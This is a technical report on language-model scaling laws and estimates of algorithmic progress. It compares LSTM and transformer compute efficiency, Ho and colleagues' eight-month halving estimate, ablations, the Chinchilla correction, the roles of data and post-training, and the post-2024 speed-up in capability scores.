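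For a modern transformer, Gundlach and colleagues found A = 86.2 and α = 0.093, with E set at 1.9. With these values, the predicted loss is 4.70 at 10^16 FLOP and 4.16 at 10^17. The tenfold increase in compute lowers the reducible part of the loss by 19%, from 2.80 to 2.26.

The law assumes that the developer spends the compute well, which mainly means choosing the right balance between the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a law in 2022 that keeps the two apart:

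L(N, D) = E + P / N^a + Q / D^b

If C = 6ND and the balance between parameters and text is the best one at every budget, this reduces to the simpler law with α = ab / (a + b). Their values of a = 0.34 and b = 0.28 give α = 0.154. A design's compute exponent therefore depends on how well it uses both extra parameters and extra text.

### Two early comparisons

In the first large study of such curves in language modelling, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which do several layers of processing within each time step, on between 0.1% and 40% of the One Billion Word text. The loss of both designs followed a power law in the amount of text, with exponents within about 1% of 0.0656. Ten times as much text lowered the loss by 14%. Increasing the number of LSTM layers from two to four raised the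 loss by about 1.5% but did not change the exponent. The researchers found the same pattern in speech recognition and concluded that a better architecture shifts the curve without making it steeper.

They did not test the transformer, so that conclusion did not cover it. Their exponent also relates loss to the amount of text, not to compute. In their experiments, the best model size grew roughly as the 0.69th power of the amount of text. If every model made a similar number of passes through its text, compute grew as the 1.69th power of the amount of text, and the exponent relating loss to compute was about 0.039.

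*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found an exponent of about 0.050 for transformers when compute is well allocated. It used different text and a different vocabulary, so the gap between 0.039 and 0.050 is only weak evidence. Its fit also left out the irreducible loss, which makes the exponent look smaller. In the modern transformer's law above, only 2.80 of the 4.70 loss at 10^16 FLOP is reducible, so the total loss falls there with an effective exponent of 0.093 × 2.80 / 4.70, or about 0.055.

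Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same text as the transformers, with the same context of 1,024 tokens. With the same number of parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens early in the context as well as transformers did but did worse on later ones, which is consistent with the LSTM's small memory. The comparison was by parameters rather than compute, so it does not show how much compute a developer saves by switching to transformers.

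### The gain between two laws

Two fitted laws are enough to calculate that saving. Let the old design have the coefficient A₁ and the exponent α₁, and the new one A₂ and α₂, with the same E. The compute-equivalent gain f(C) is the number for which the new design, using C / f(C), matches the old design using C. Setting the losses equal cancels E:

A₁ × C^(−α₁) = A₂ × (C / f(C))^(−α₂)

Solving for f(C) gives

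f(C) = (A₁ / A₂)^(1/α₂) × C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

If α₁ and α₂ are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. Even a small reduction in loss can then save a lot of compute. If both exponents are 0.06 and the new design's reducible loss is 10% lower, the gain is (1 / 0.9)^(1/0.06), or about 5.8, which means the old design needs about 5.8 times as much compute to reach the same loss. If the new design's loss falls faster with compute, so that α₂ is larger than α₁, then 1 − α₁/α₂ is positive and the gain grows with compute.

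In an invented example with E = 2, the old design has A₁ = 40 and α₁ = 0.06, and the new one has A₂ = 76.2 and α₂ = 0.08. The exponent of C in the gain is 1 − 0.06/0.08 = 0.25, so the gain grows tenfold each time compute grows 10,000-fold.

| Old design's compute (FLOP) | Loss | New design's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 7.78 | 10^14 | 1 |
| 10^18 | 5.33 | 10^17 | 10 |
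| 10^22 | 3.91 | 10^20 | 100 |

A researcher who tested LSTMs and transformers only at 10^14 FLOP would see no reason to switch to transformers, and at smaller budgets LSTMs would perform better.

A phrase such as "the gain at 10^22 FLOP" is ambiguous, though, because it matters which design gets the 10^22. In the table it is the old one. If the new design gets it instead, the old one needs about 460 times as much to keep up, not 100 times. The formula for the gain in terms of the new design's compute is

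gain = (A₁ / A₂)^(1/α₁) × C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

The two formulas give the same result when the exponents are equal, but can give very different results when they are not. This affects how to interpret the best-known figures for the transformer.

### The experiments with small models

Gundlach and colleagues first published their experiments in November 2025 and revised them during 2026. They trained small LSTMs and transformers, with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, on the same web text and fitted a scaling law to each design. They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual recommendation, so that no run stopped before reaching its most efficient point.

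They tuned the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, separately for each design. They tried eight learning rates in short runs at each of 11 model widths, estimated the best rate for each width, and fitted a curve to those estimates to predict the best rate for every size.

The LSTM had a single layer and followed a strong recipe from just before the transformer, by Melis and colleagues (2017). A two-layer version did worse at every size tested and improved more slowly. Unlike in the original recipe, the LSTM was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. There was plenty of fresh text to train on, so dropout only made the results worse.

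They also trained a transformer without four later refinements, to approximate the 2017 original. The last column below follows from the exponents.

| Design | α | A | Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 31,000-fold |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 2,400-fold |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 1,700-fold |

If these slopes hold, a developer had a much better reason to pay for a very large training run with a transformer than with an LSTM. The 2017-style transformer already had most of this advantage, and later refinements barely changed the slope.

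The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, which is easy to reach, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. An earlier version of the paper gave 6.28 and 26. These figures mostly describe the fitted lines. Comparing individual training runs at a loss of 5.3 gives 5.9 instead of 7.9.

The 29-fold gain seems to depend on extending the LSTM's fitted line slightly beyond its largest run. According to the fitted law, the transformer reaches 4.4 with about 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP, so the LSTM would need about 10^18. The largest LSTM run used only about 10^17, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. The experiments therefore show that the gain grows with compute, but they directly establish it only up to somewhere between 10-fold and 30-fold.

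### From 29-fold to 352-fold

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the lines to estimate a gain of 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 100,000 times the compute of their largest runs. Nobody has trained an ordinary LSTM at that scale to check the estimate.

In the two figures, C appears to be the transformer's compute, not the LSTM's. The figures also appear to apply to an early transformer whose developer follows the 2020 advice of Kaplan and colleagues to use most additional compute for a larger model and relatively little for more text. Later work found this inefficient for large training runs.

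The published coefficients support this reading. For the 2017-style transformer at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the second formula gives a gain of about 1,400. By the paper's calculation, following the 2020 advice wastes a factor of about 3.7 at that budget. This leaves a gain of roughly 380, which is close to 352 given that the published exponents are rounded. With a modern transformer and a good balance of parameters and text, the same formula gives about 3,600. If the LSTM gets the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead, the modern transformer's gain is only about 365, which is close to the published figure by coincidence. Even if the fitted lines are exactly right, the size of the gain therefore depends on the version of the transformer, the balance of parameters and text, and which model gets the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

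### Other estimates of the transformer's gain

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used the translation results from the paper that introduced the transformer to estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain. The lower figure comes from dividing 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP for an earlier system by 3.3 × 10^18 for the smaller transformer, and the upper one from dividing 1.2 × 10^21 by 2.3 × 10^19 for the larger transformer. They also classified the transformer as an innovation whose main benefits appear at high compute.

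Both comparisons are with ensembles of the convolutional network ConvS2S, not with LSTMs, and using ensembles makes the gain look larger. Sanderson and colleagues also attribute the lower figure to English-to-French translation, but the 7.7 × 10^19 is for English to German, and the smaller transformer did worse than its main rivals on French. Compared with single models on German, the smaller transformer used only three to seven times less compute. The range of 20 to 50 is therefore reasonable for translation ensembles but is weak evidence about LSTM language models.

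In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to published results for about 230 language models, 103 of them transformers. The law included an extra term for whether a model was a transformer. In the 2024 conference version, being a transformer lowered the reducible loss by 5.4%, equivalent to using 9.6 times as much compute (90% confidence interval 4.3 to 34.5). The preprint put the compute gain at 7.2 times. Both versions describe the gain as nearly two years of progress in algorithms.

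Yet Gundlach and colleagues cite the same work for a 60-fold gain. The two descriptions cannot refer to the same estimate. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 2^(24/8), or 8, in two years, which agrees with 7.2 and 9.6. A 60-fold gain would take almost four years.

The figure of 60 probably comes from Ho and colleagues, who quote an older result by Hernandez and Brown (2020) that the 2017 transformer matched a 2014 LSTM system on English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute. That reduction reflects three years of changes to translation systems, not only the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and it is not Ho and colleagues' own estimate for language models.

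| Estimate | Basis | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2014 LSTM and 2017 transformer, translation | 61 |
| Christiano | Published translation scores | About 10 and 100 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Translation, mainly against ensembles | 20–50 |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit to language models | 7.2, later 9.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Controlled training runs and fitted lines | 7.9 and 29 |
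| Gundlach and colleagues, large budgets | Extrapolation | 77 and 352 |

The low figure from Ho and colleagues does not refute the high extrapolations. Their main model assumes the same exponents for every design, so it can hardly detect a gain that grows with scale. Its estimate rises only from 8.4 at 10^22 FLOP to 9.6 at 10^25. They also tried versions with different exponents, which fitted the data almost as well, so the data do not settle whether the exponents differ. They did not control for the length of the test texts, and longer texts would probably favour transformers.

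### How much to trust the extrapolation

Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude is less risky for the transformer than for the LSTM. Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers' loss followed a power law over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Small experiments can also reproduce much of what larger ones show. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) recovered several essential results about transformers using models with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens. LSTMs have no comparable record, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on how they scale. Their own fits used only results from 10^16 FLOP upwards, which leaves little more than a tenfold range of compute for the LSTM.

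Tuning is probably a bigger problem than the length of the line. When Gundlach and colleagues turned off dropout in an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters, its loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's own fitted curve, the same improvement would take about eight times as much compute, which matches the transformer's entire measured advantage at the easier threshold. If one setting matters that much, another that nobody has tried could close much of the gap or change the slope. The researchers accept this possibility, noting that the field took years to learn how to scale transformers well and that LSTMs might need a similar effort.

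The transformer's slope is better supported, because its exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues (2024) found in a separate study with the same tokenizer and slightly different text.

Two other choices in the experiments could bias the measured gap in opposite directions. The texts were only 128 tokens long, which hides the LSTM's weakness on long contexts and may make the gap too small. But training traced the effect of the LSTM's weights back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have stopped it from learning to use even those short texts fully. It is hard to tell which effect is larger without repeating the experiments.

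Another objection is that earlier researchers repeatedly found that architecture hardly affects the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues, who studied recurrent networks, and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found little difference between several transformer designs and an LSTM-transformer hybrid. But both groups measured the exponent for data, and two designs can share that exponent while having different exponents for compute. If both have a data exponent b of 0.28, a design with a parameter exponent a of 0.34 has a compute exponent of 0.154, while one with a = 0.20 has 0.117 because it makes poorer use of extra parameters.

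Droppo and Elibol (2021), however, compared LSTMs and transformers on models of speech sounds and found a steeper exponent for the transformer. The earlier comparison of the xLSTM with transformers showed that some newer recurrent designs keep up as compute grows, so a shallow slope is probably a weakness of the old LSTM rather than of recurrence itself.

The exponent also depends on what a model has to learn. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on text from a series of ever simpler language models, ending with one that picks each word using only the word before it. The exponents changed steadily as the text became simpler. The researchers also found scaling laws in data with no power-law structure, so the exponent does not just reflect a power law in the data. The gap between 0.067 and 0.093, measured on web text, may therefore be different for other data, such as computer code.

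Gundlach and colleagues tested how much such errors would matter by making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger. Their main estimate of the combined gain from all the innovations they studied is 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute. When they kept the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed at its measured value, this total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The other innovations do not depend on the LSTM's slope, so nearly all of this variation should come from the transformer's share. Its 352-fold gain would then range from about 50-fold to 3,800-fold.

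Keeping the coefficient A fixed instead gives a far wider range, from 17 to 2.16 million. This test is less useful because C^(−α) equals 1 at 1 FLOP whatever the exponent, so the line pivots there and even a small change in slope moves it far from the measured losses. Changing the irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 made much less difference in either case.

The statistical errors are tiny by comparison, at most 0.001 on each exponent, but they only measure how closely the lines fit these runs. The paper's revisions are a better guide to the uncertainty. Gundlach and colleagues' 2026 conference abstract gives the total as 6,930, about twice the latest figure. The transformer's advantage likely grows with compute, and a gain of around 10 for small models is well supported. For a run of 10^22 FLOP, the evidence does not determine the gain to within a factor of ten.

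### Compute is not time

A scaling law relates loss to compute, without accounting for how long training takes. It predicts the same loss whether a run takes a month or takes three days on ten times as many chips. It also leaves out the LSTM's slow sequential processing, so an LSTM that needs 7.9 times as many operations as a transformer may take far more than 7.9 times as many days to train, unless it is a newer design that trains in parallel.

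Kaplan and colleagues came closest to a law of training time with a formula for the number of sequential training steps. They found that the best number of steps grows as the 0.03rd power of compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute needs only 23% more steps. This assumes that the extra compute goes mainly to larger models and larger batches, advice that later researchers revised. Even if the formula held, the time each step takes would still depend on the hardware.

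The yearly rate of improvement depends on both the scaling law and how fast compute grows. At 4.5-fold growth a year, the scaling laws imply that reducible loss falls by 13% a year for the modern transformer and 10% for the LSTM. If compute only doubled each year, the transformer's reducible loss would fall by 6% a year under the same law.

This dependence can make a single invention look like years of steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, a researcher who measures efficiency against the old LSTM will record an extra tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms did not change after the switch.

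## How much better algorithms and data contributed

Software progress is hard to measure because nobody retrains the same model every year with that year's best methods. Some researchers collect published results from many models and attribute to software the improvement that growth in compute cannot explain. Others rebuild old methods and test them against newer ones. Estimates from both approaches range from about 1.6-fold to 10-fold a year, and much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count.

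### The eight-month halving time

The figure most often quoted, a halving of the compute requirement every eight months, comes from published results. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues started from the scaling law that separates the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D. They then let both improve with time:

L = E + P / (N × e^(mt))^a + Q / (D × e^(nt))^b

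Here t is the number of years since a reference date. A model from a later year performs as if it had more parameters and more training text than it has, and m and n set how fast this advantage grows. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (m + n) years. If m + n is 1.04, the compute needed halves every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.8 each year.

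The researchers gathered more than 400 models that had results on the Penn Treebank or two collections of Wikipedia text. About 230 had all the data the formula needs. The researchers tried around 90 versions of the formula and favoured those that best predicted the results of models left out of the fit. "Eight months" is a rounded summary of the estimates from several versions. The preferred version gave 8.4 months in the preprint and 6.1 in the conference paper.

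The uncertainty also grew between the preprint and the conference paper. The preprint's 95% interval for the preferred version was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or roughly 1.8- to 6.3-fold a year. The conference paper gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5- to 64-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the rate at two- to sixfold a year, which matches the preprint's narrower range.

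Ho and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that software improvements from 2014 to 2023 raised performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so software supplied about 42% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. They warned that no comparison in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain, and that some gains probably depend on scale.

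They also used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to estimate each factor's share of the gains. The method changes the factors from their old values to their new ones, one at a time and in every possible order, and averages how much each change improves the prediction. Larger models and more text accounted for 60 to 95% of the gains, and better algorithms for 5 to 40%. Algorithms contributed about 44% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-led the work, explains in MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4* that algorithms probably kept improving at a steady rate while the growth of compute sped up.

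There is little evidence that software progress accelerated after the transformer. When the researchers allowed the halving time to change once, at the start of 2017, they found much faster progress afterwards. With other cut-off years between 2016 and 2020, the rate changed only slightly. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though their test could easily have missed a modest one.

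### When better laboratories choose different amounts of compute

The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025) pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption can bias the result, because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

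If the better laboratories also train on more data, the formula attributes all of their lower loss to the extra data because it doesn't account for their better methods. This overstates the value of data and understates software progress. The bias reverses if good methods let a laboratory take the lead with a smaller run while its rivals use more data to make up for weaker methods. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second. The size of the bias depends on how much laboratories are assumed to differ in quality.

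One piece of evidence suggests that the published rate of progress is too high. Experiments that hold methods fixed put the data exponent b at around 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. They calculate the rate by dividing the time trend by this exponent, so using 0.37 would make the rate about a ninth as large. Applying the same correction to the whole estimate would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset, but Anson Ho later called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in an Epoch AI newsletter.

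Laboratories differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimated a separate level of efficiency for each major developer. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times as efficiently. Even among models from one developer in one period, the least efficient tenth needed at least 41 times as much compute as the most efficient tenth.

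After allowing for these differences, they found that shared progress had cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. This rate, about 3.5-fold a year, is close to the older estimate and far from the ninefold correction. However, their model holds each developer's advantage constant, and a developer can still choose the size of each run after learning how efficient its latest methods are. The bias Whitfill described could therefore remain.

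Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but this share may be too high because they may overstate how much compute grew. They report nearly 5,000-fold growth from the best early model, Llama 2 70B, to the best late one, GPT-4.5. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on two trillion tokens, which the usual rule converts to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A 5,000-fold increase would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than four times the estimate for the much later GPT-6 Astra. In their data, software mattered more below the frontier. The compute used in the smallest run by a major developer to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold.

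### Testing the improvements one by one

Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild the total from its parts. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Researchers call this kind of test an ablation.

| Change | What it affects | Gain on its own |
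|---|---|---|
| GeLU to SwiGLU | The non-linear function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | How the model represents word order | 1.44 |
| Normalising before attention, not after | How each layer keeps its numbers in range | 1.87 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How step size changes during training | Under 1.05 |
| SGD to AdamW | The rule for adjusting the weights | 1.67 |

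These gains are small compared with 22,000. They are also generally smaller than the figures in the papers that first proposed the changes, which suggests that inventors tend to test their ideas under favourable conditions.

The gains from separate improvements don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four refinements at once to build their 2017-style transformer. Multiplying the separate effects gave a predicted 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the fitted curves showed only a 1.33-fold loss. When they included the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, the prediction was 21.7-fold and the result was 7.9-fold. They suggest that the parts of a modern recipe suit one another, so putting one old part into it does more damage than using a full set of old parts.

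The size of this overlap is uncertain, though. The figure of 21.7 is roughly 3.55 multiplied by a sixfold gain from the LSTM to the 2017-style transformer, so both comparisons reflect the same shortfall. That shortfall is much smaller when the comparison uses individual training runs instead of fitted curves, because the four refinements then have a combined gain of 2.7-fold rather than 1.33-fold.

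Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their 7.9-fold gain by three estimates from other work: 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined gain at this small scale is 76-fold, still far below 22,000-fold. To explain the rest, they turned to innovations whose gain grows with compute.

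### Two large steps and the Chinchilla correction

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier of 2023, the total comes to about 3,360-fold. Most of it is the 352-fold extrapolated gain from the LSTM to the transformer. Taking logarithms gives each part a share:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
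| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

The second row covers the correction of a mistake in how developers divided their compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised that model size should grow in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73, and the amount of text in proportion to compute raised to only 0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at similar rates. This change is called the Chinchilla correction, after a model they trained to demonstrate it.

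The formulas that Gundlach and colleagues give make it possible to compare the two recipes at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

| | 2020 advice | 2022 advice |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 5.8 billion |
| Training tokens | 43 billion | 370 billion |
| Loss due to limited model size | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Loss due to limited text | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Total reducible loss | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Developers who followed the 2020 advice trained very large models on too little text. With the same kind of transformer, a run that balances model size and data well needs 3.7 times less compute to reach the same loss.

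This gain also depends on scale. The two recipes coincide at about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, and the same formulas put the gain at about sevenfold by 10^23. This may help explain why the mistake lasted two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs. Epoch AI reports that Ho and colleagues had estimated the correction to be worth 8 to 16 months of ordinary software progress, or a two- to fourfold gain.

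Comparing the rebuilt total of 3,360 (6,930 in the original version of the paper) with the older estimate of 22,000 understates the gap, because the two cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues count from 2012 to 2023 and describe the 22,000 as covering the same years, but Ho and colleagues calculated it for the nine years from 2014. Over 11 years, halving every eight months would give a gain of about 93,000-fold. The yearly rates are a fairer comparison, at 2.1-fold for the rebuilt total and 2.8-fold for the older estimate.

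Better data, which the 3,360 figure excludes, could explain part of the gap. Including the earlier factors of 3 for data and 1.6 for tokens would raise the total to about 16,000. Alex Fogelson, who co-wrote the paper, has stressed that the team does not claim data must account for the remainder. The total is so sensitive to the LSTM's slope that an error in the extrapolation could also be large enough to close the gap or widen it.

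### The same models, with and without progress

If gains depend on scale, the rate of software progress also depends on which older method researchers use as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, all built to one recipe, that use more compute each year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. They are always about twice as efficient as dense transformers, which use every parameter for every token, so there is no growth relative to that baseline.

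The transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as roughly the 0.39th power of the transformer's training compute, based on exponents fitted to small models. When that compute grows 3.5-fold a year, the larger runs alone increase the gain by about 63% a year.

The usual way to estimate software progress cannot separate this effect from new inventions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says this method assumes that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Researchers calculate A by dividing capability by compute. The paper contrasts this with an extreme case in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms then help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. With T fixed, capability would never exceed T².

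Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments show a gain that grows with compute, so a single yearly rate is misleading unless it is stated with a reference method and a scale. The paper goes too far in treating these results as conclusive proof that the usual assumption is wrong, because the LSTM data end near 10^17 FLOP.

Counting hardware improvements twice can also inflate the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company whose utilisation drops from 60% to 40% when it adds more chips, and whose engineers then restore it to 60%. They might record this as a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms, but anyone who calculates training compute from the number of chips and a utilisation of 60% has already counted that gain.

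### Better data or better models

Estimates based on published results also cannot easily separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. A model may need less data because it learns more efficiently or because the data is better. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains most of the improvement, although he sees signs that new designs and training methods have begun to matter more.

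In September 2026 two researchers published an experiment that varied algorithms and data separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly documented model, and differ in design, training rule and starting weights. The text collections run from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked by Reddit users, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and was filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text.

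They trained combinations of these recipes and collections with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different collections are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better model recipes. Better data accounted for about two thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

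Together, the two sets of improvements gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying their separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44-fold. The researchers nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding separate effects for the recipe and the data explained 88% of the variation in scores at a slightly smaller budget. Those scores are noisy, and each combination in that comparison was trained only once. The gap between 15 and 44 still suggests that the improvements overlap, as they did in the ablations.

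The rate of 1.57-fold is consistent with the idea that two large steps dominated the earlier gains, because the experiment leaves out both. Every recipe uses a transformer, so the switch from the LSTM is not measured. The researchers also found the best balance of parameters and text for every combination, which excludes the gain from the Chinchilla correction. The experiment therefore measures only the remaining progress, and only for small models.

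The researchers doubt that the advantage of data over recipes holds at larger scales. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text. A large model has more capacity, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. Many improvements to model design make large runs possible by keeping training stable or reducing the memory a model needs, so they bring little gain in small runs that would have worked without them.

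The choice of tests may also have favoured some datasets. The Pile, a collection that includes computer code, scientific papers and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. This is unsurprising because the test questions were written in ordinary English, and a coding test might have reversed the order. The experiment did not cover text written by experts or generated by other models, which developers now use widely.

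A rough breakdown of nanochat's 600-fold cost advantage over GPT-2 also suggests that data matters. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a factor of 8 to better data, 5 to better learning methods, 2.5 to more efficient use of the hardware and 6 to cheaper hardware. Only the first two reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The breakdown is a guess by an author who says he has no experience training language models. However, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the ablation work, estimates 1.6-fold a year even with data and model size held fixed. That is much faster than the 1.24-fold that the September experiment found for model recipes alone, so the division between data and methods remains uncertain.

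### Adding post-training

Most of these estimates largely leave out post-training, now a major part of building leading models. In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess was that software progress is about tenfold a year when all training compute is counted, with an 80% interval of two- to 50-fold. Developers publish too little about post-training for anyone to fit a reliable trend. By one of the few available figures, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved on some science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with ten times the compute.

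Ho himself found the implications of such a rate hard to believe. At tenfold a year, software would have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, though the two models' designs do not look that different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains both help explain this, but is not sure they are enough.

Some of the apparent gain also comes from not counting all the compute. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of BERT's training compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, but it doesn't show that a developer could have trained the larger model with less.

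Direct comparisons between models do not narrow the range much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched the capability of older ones with less compute. According to Epoch AI, the paper's central estimate by this method was a tenfold reduction in compute each year, but individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold. The study had too few suitable models to test whether the gain depends on scale.

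| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2023–2024 | About 3.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Frontier models compared with LSTMs, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| September 2026 experiment | Recipes and data for small transformers, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
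| Ho's judgement | All training, including post-training | About 10-fold |

Whether software or compute contributed more depends on the estimated rate of software improvement. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software improves 2.8-fold, software accounts for about 41% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If software improves tenfold a year, it accounts for about 60%. The earlier finding that compute mattered more applies to pre-training up to 2023 and may no longer hold.

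### Steady invention, a few large steps or better data

Researchers broadly agree that developers need less compute each year to match an older model's performance, and that most individual refinements to the transformer have brought small gains. They disagree about what produced the rest of the improvement in efficiency.

Progress may have come from a steady supply of inventions. The eight-month trend fits this, and the ablations may have missed many of them. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply in the online debate, lists methods that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including new forms of attention, much finer divisions into experts and newer training rules. But most of these appeared after 2023, so they cannot explain the trend up to then.

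Another possible explanation is that a few large algorithmic advances became more valuable as compute grew. This would explain why measured progress was so fast even though the individual refinements were small. It fits the recent period less well, since Ho notes that capabilities kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data more likely explains that improvement. Experiments on small models support the data explanation more directly than the others, but nobody has shown that data matters as much at the frontier.

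Larger experiments could help settle the question. The fitted laws predict that an LSTM trained with 10^19 FLOP, the largest budget in the September experiment, would need about 50 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach the same loss. Training a few well-tuned LSTMs at that budget would extend their measured range a hundredfold and test whether the transformer's advantage keeps growing.

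## Why progress sped up again after 2024

Researchers have too few measurements from around 2017 to tell whether the pace of improvement changed then. The more plentiful measurements since 2022 suggest that the best models improved faster from 2024 onwards. Researchers can use this change to test whether growth in training compute sets the pace. If it does, compute should also have started growing faster at about that time.

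### A bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The best ECI score rose 1.85 times as fast after April 2024 as before, according to Epoch AI's analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI kept only the 17 models that set a new record. It fitted two straight lines to their scores, joined at a single date, and tried 5,000 dates to find the one that gave the smallest squared errors. That date was 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before it and by 15.5 a year afterwards.

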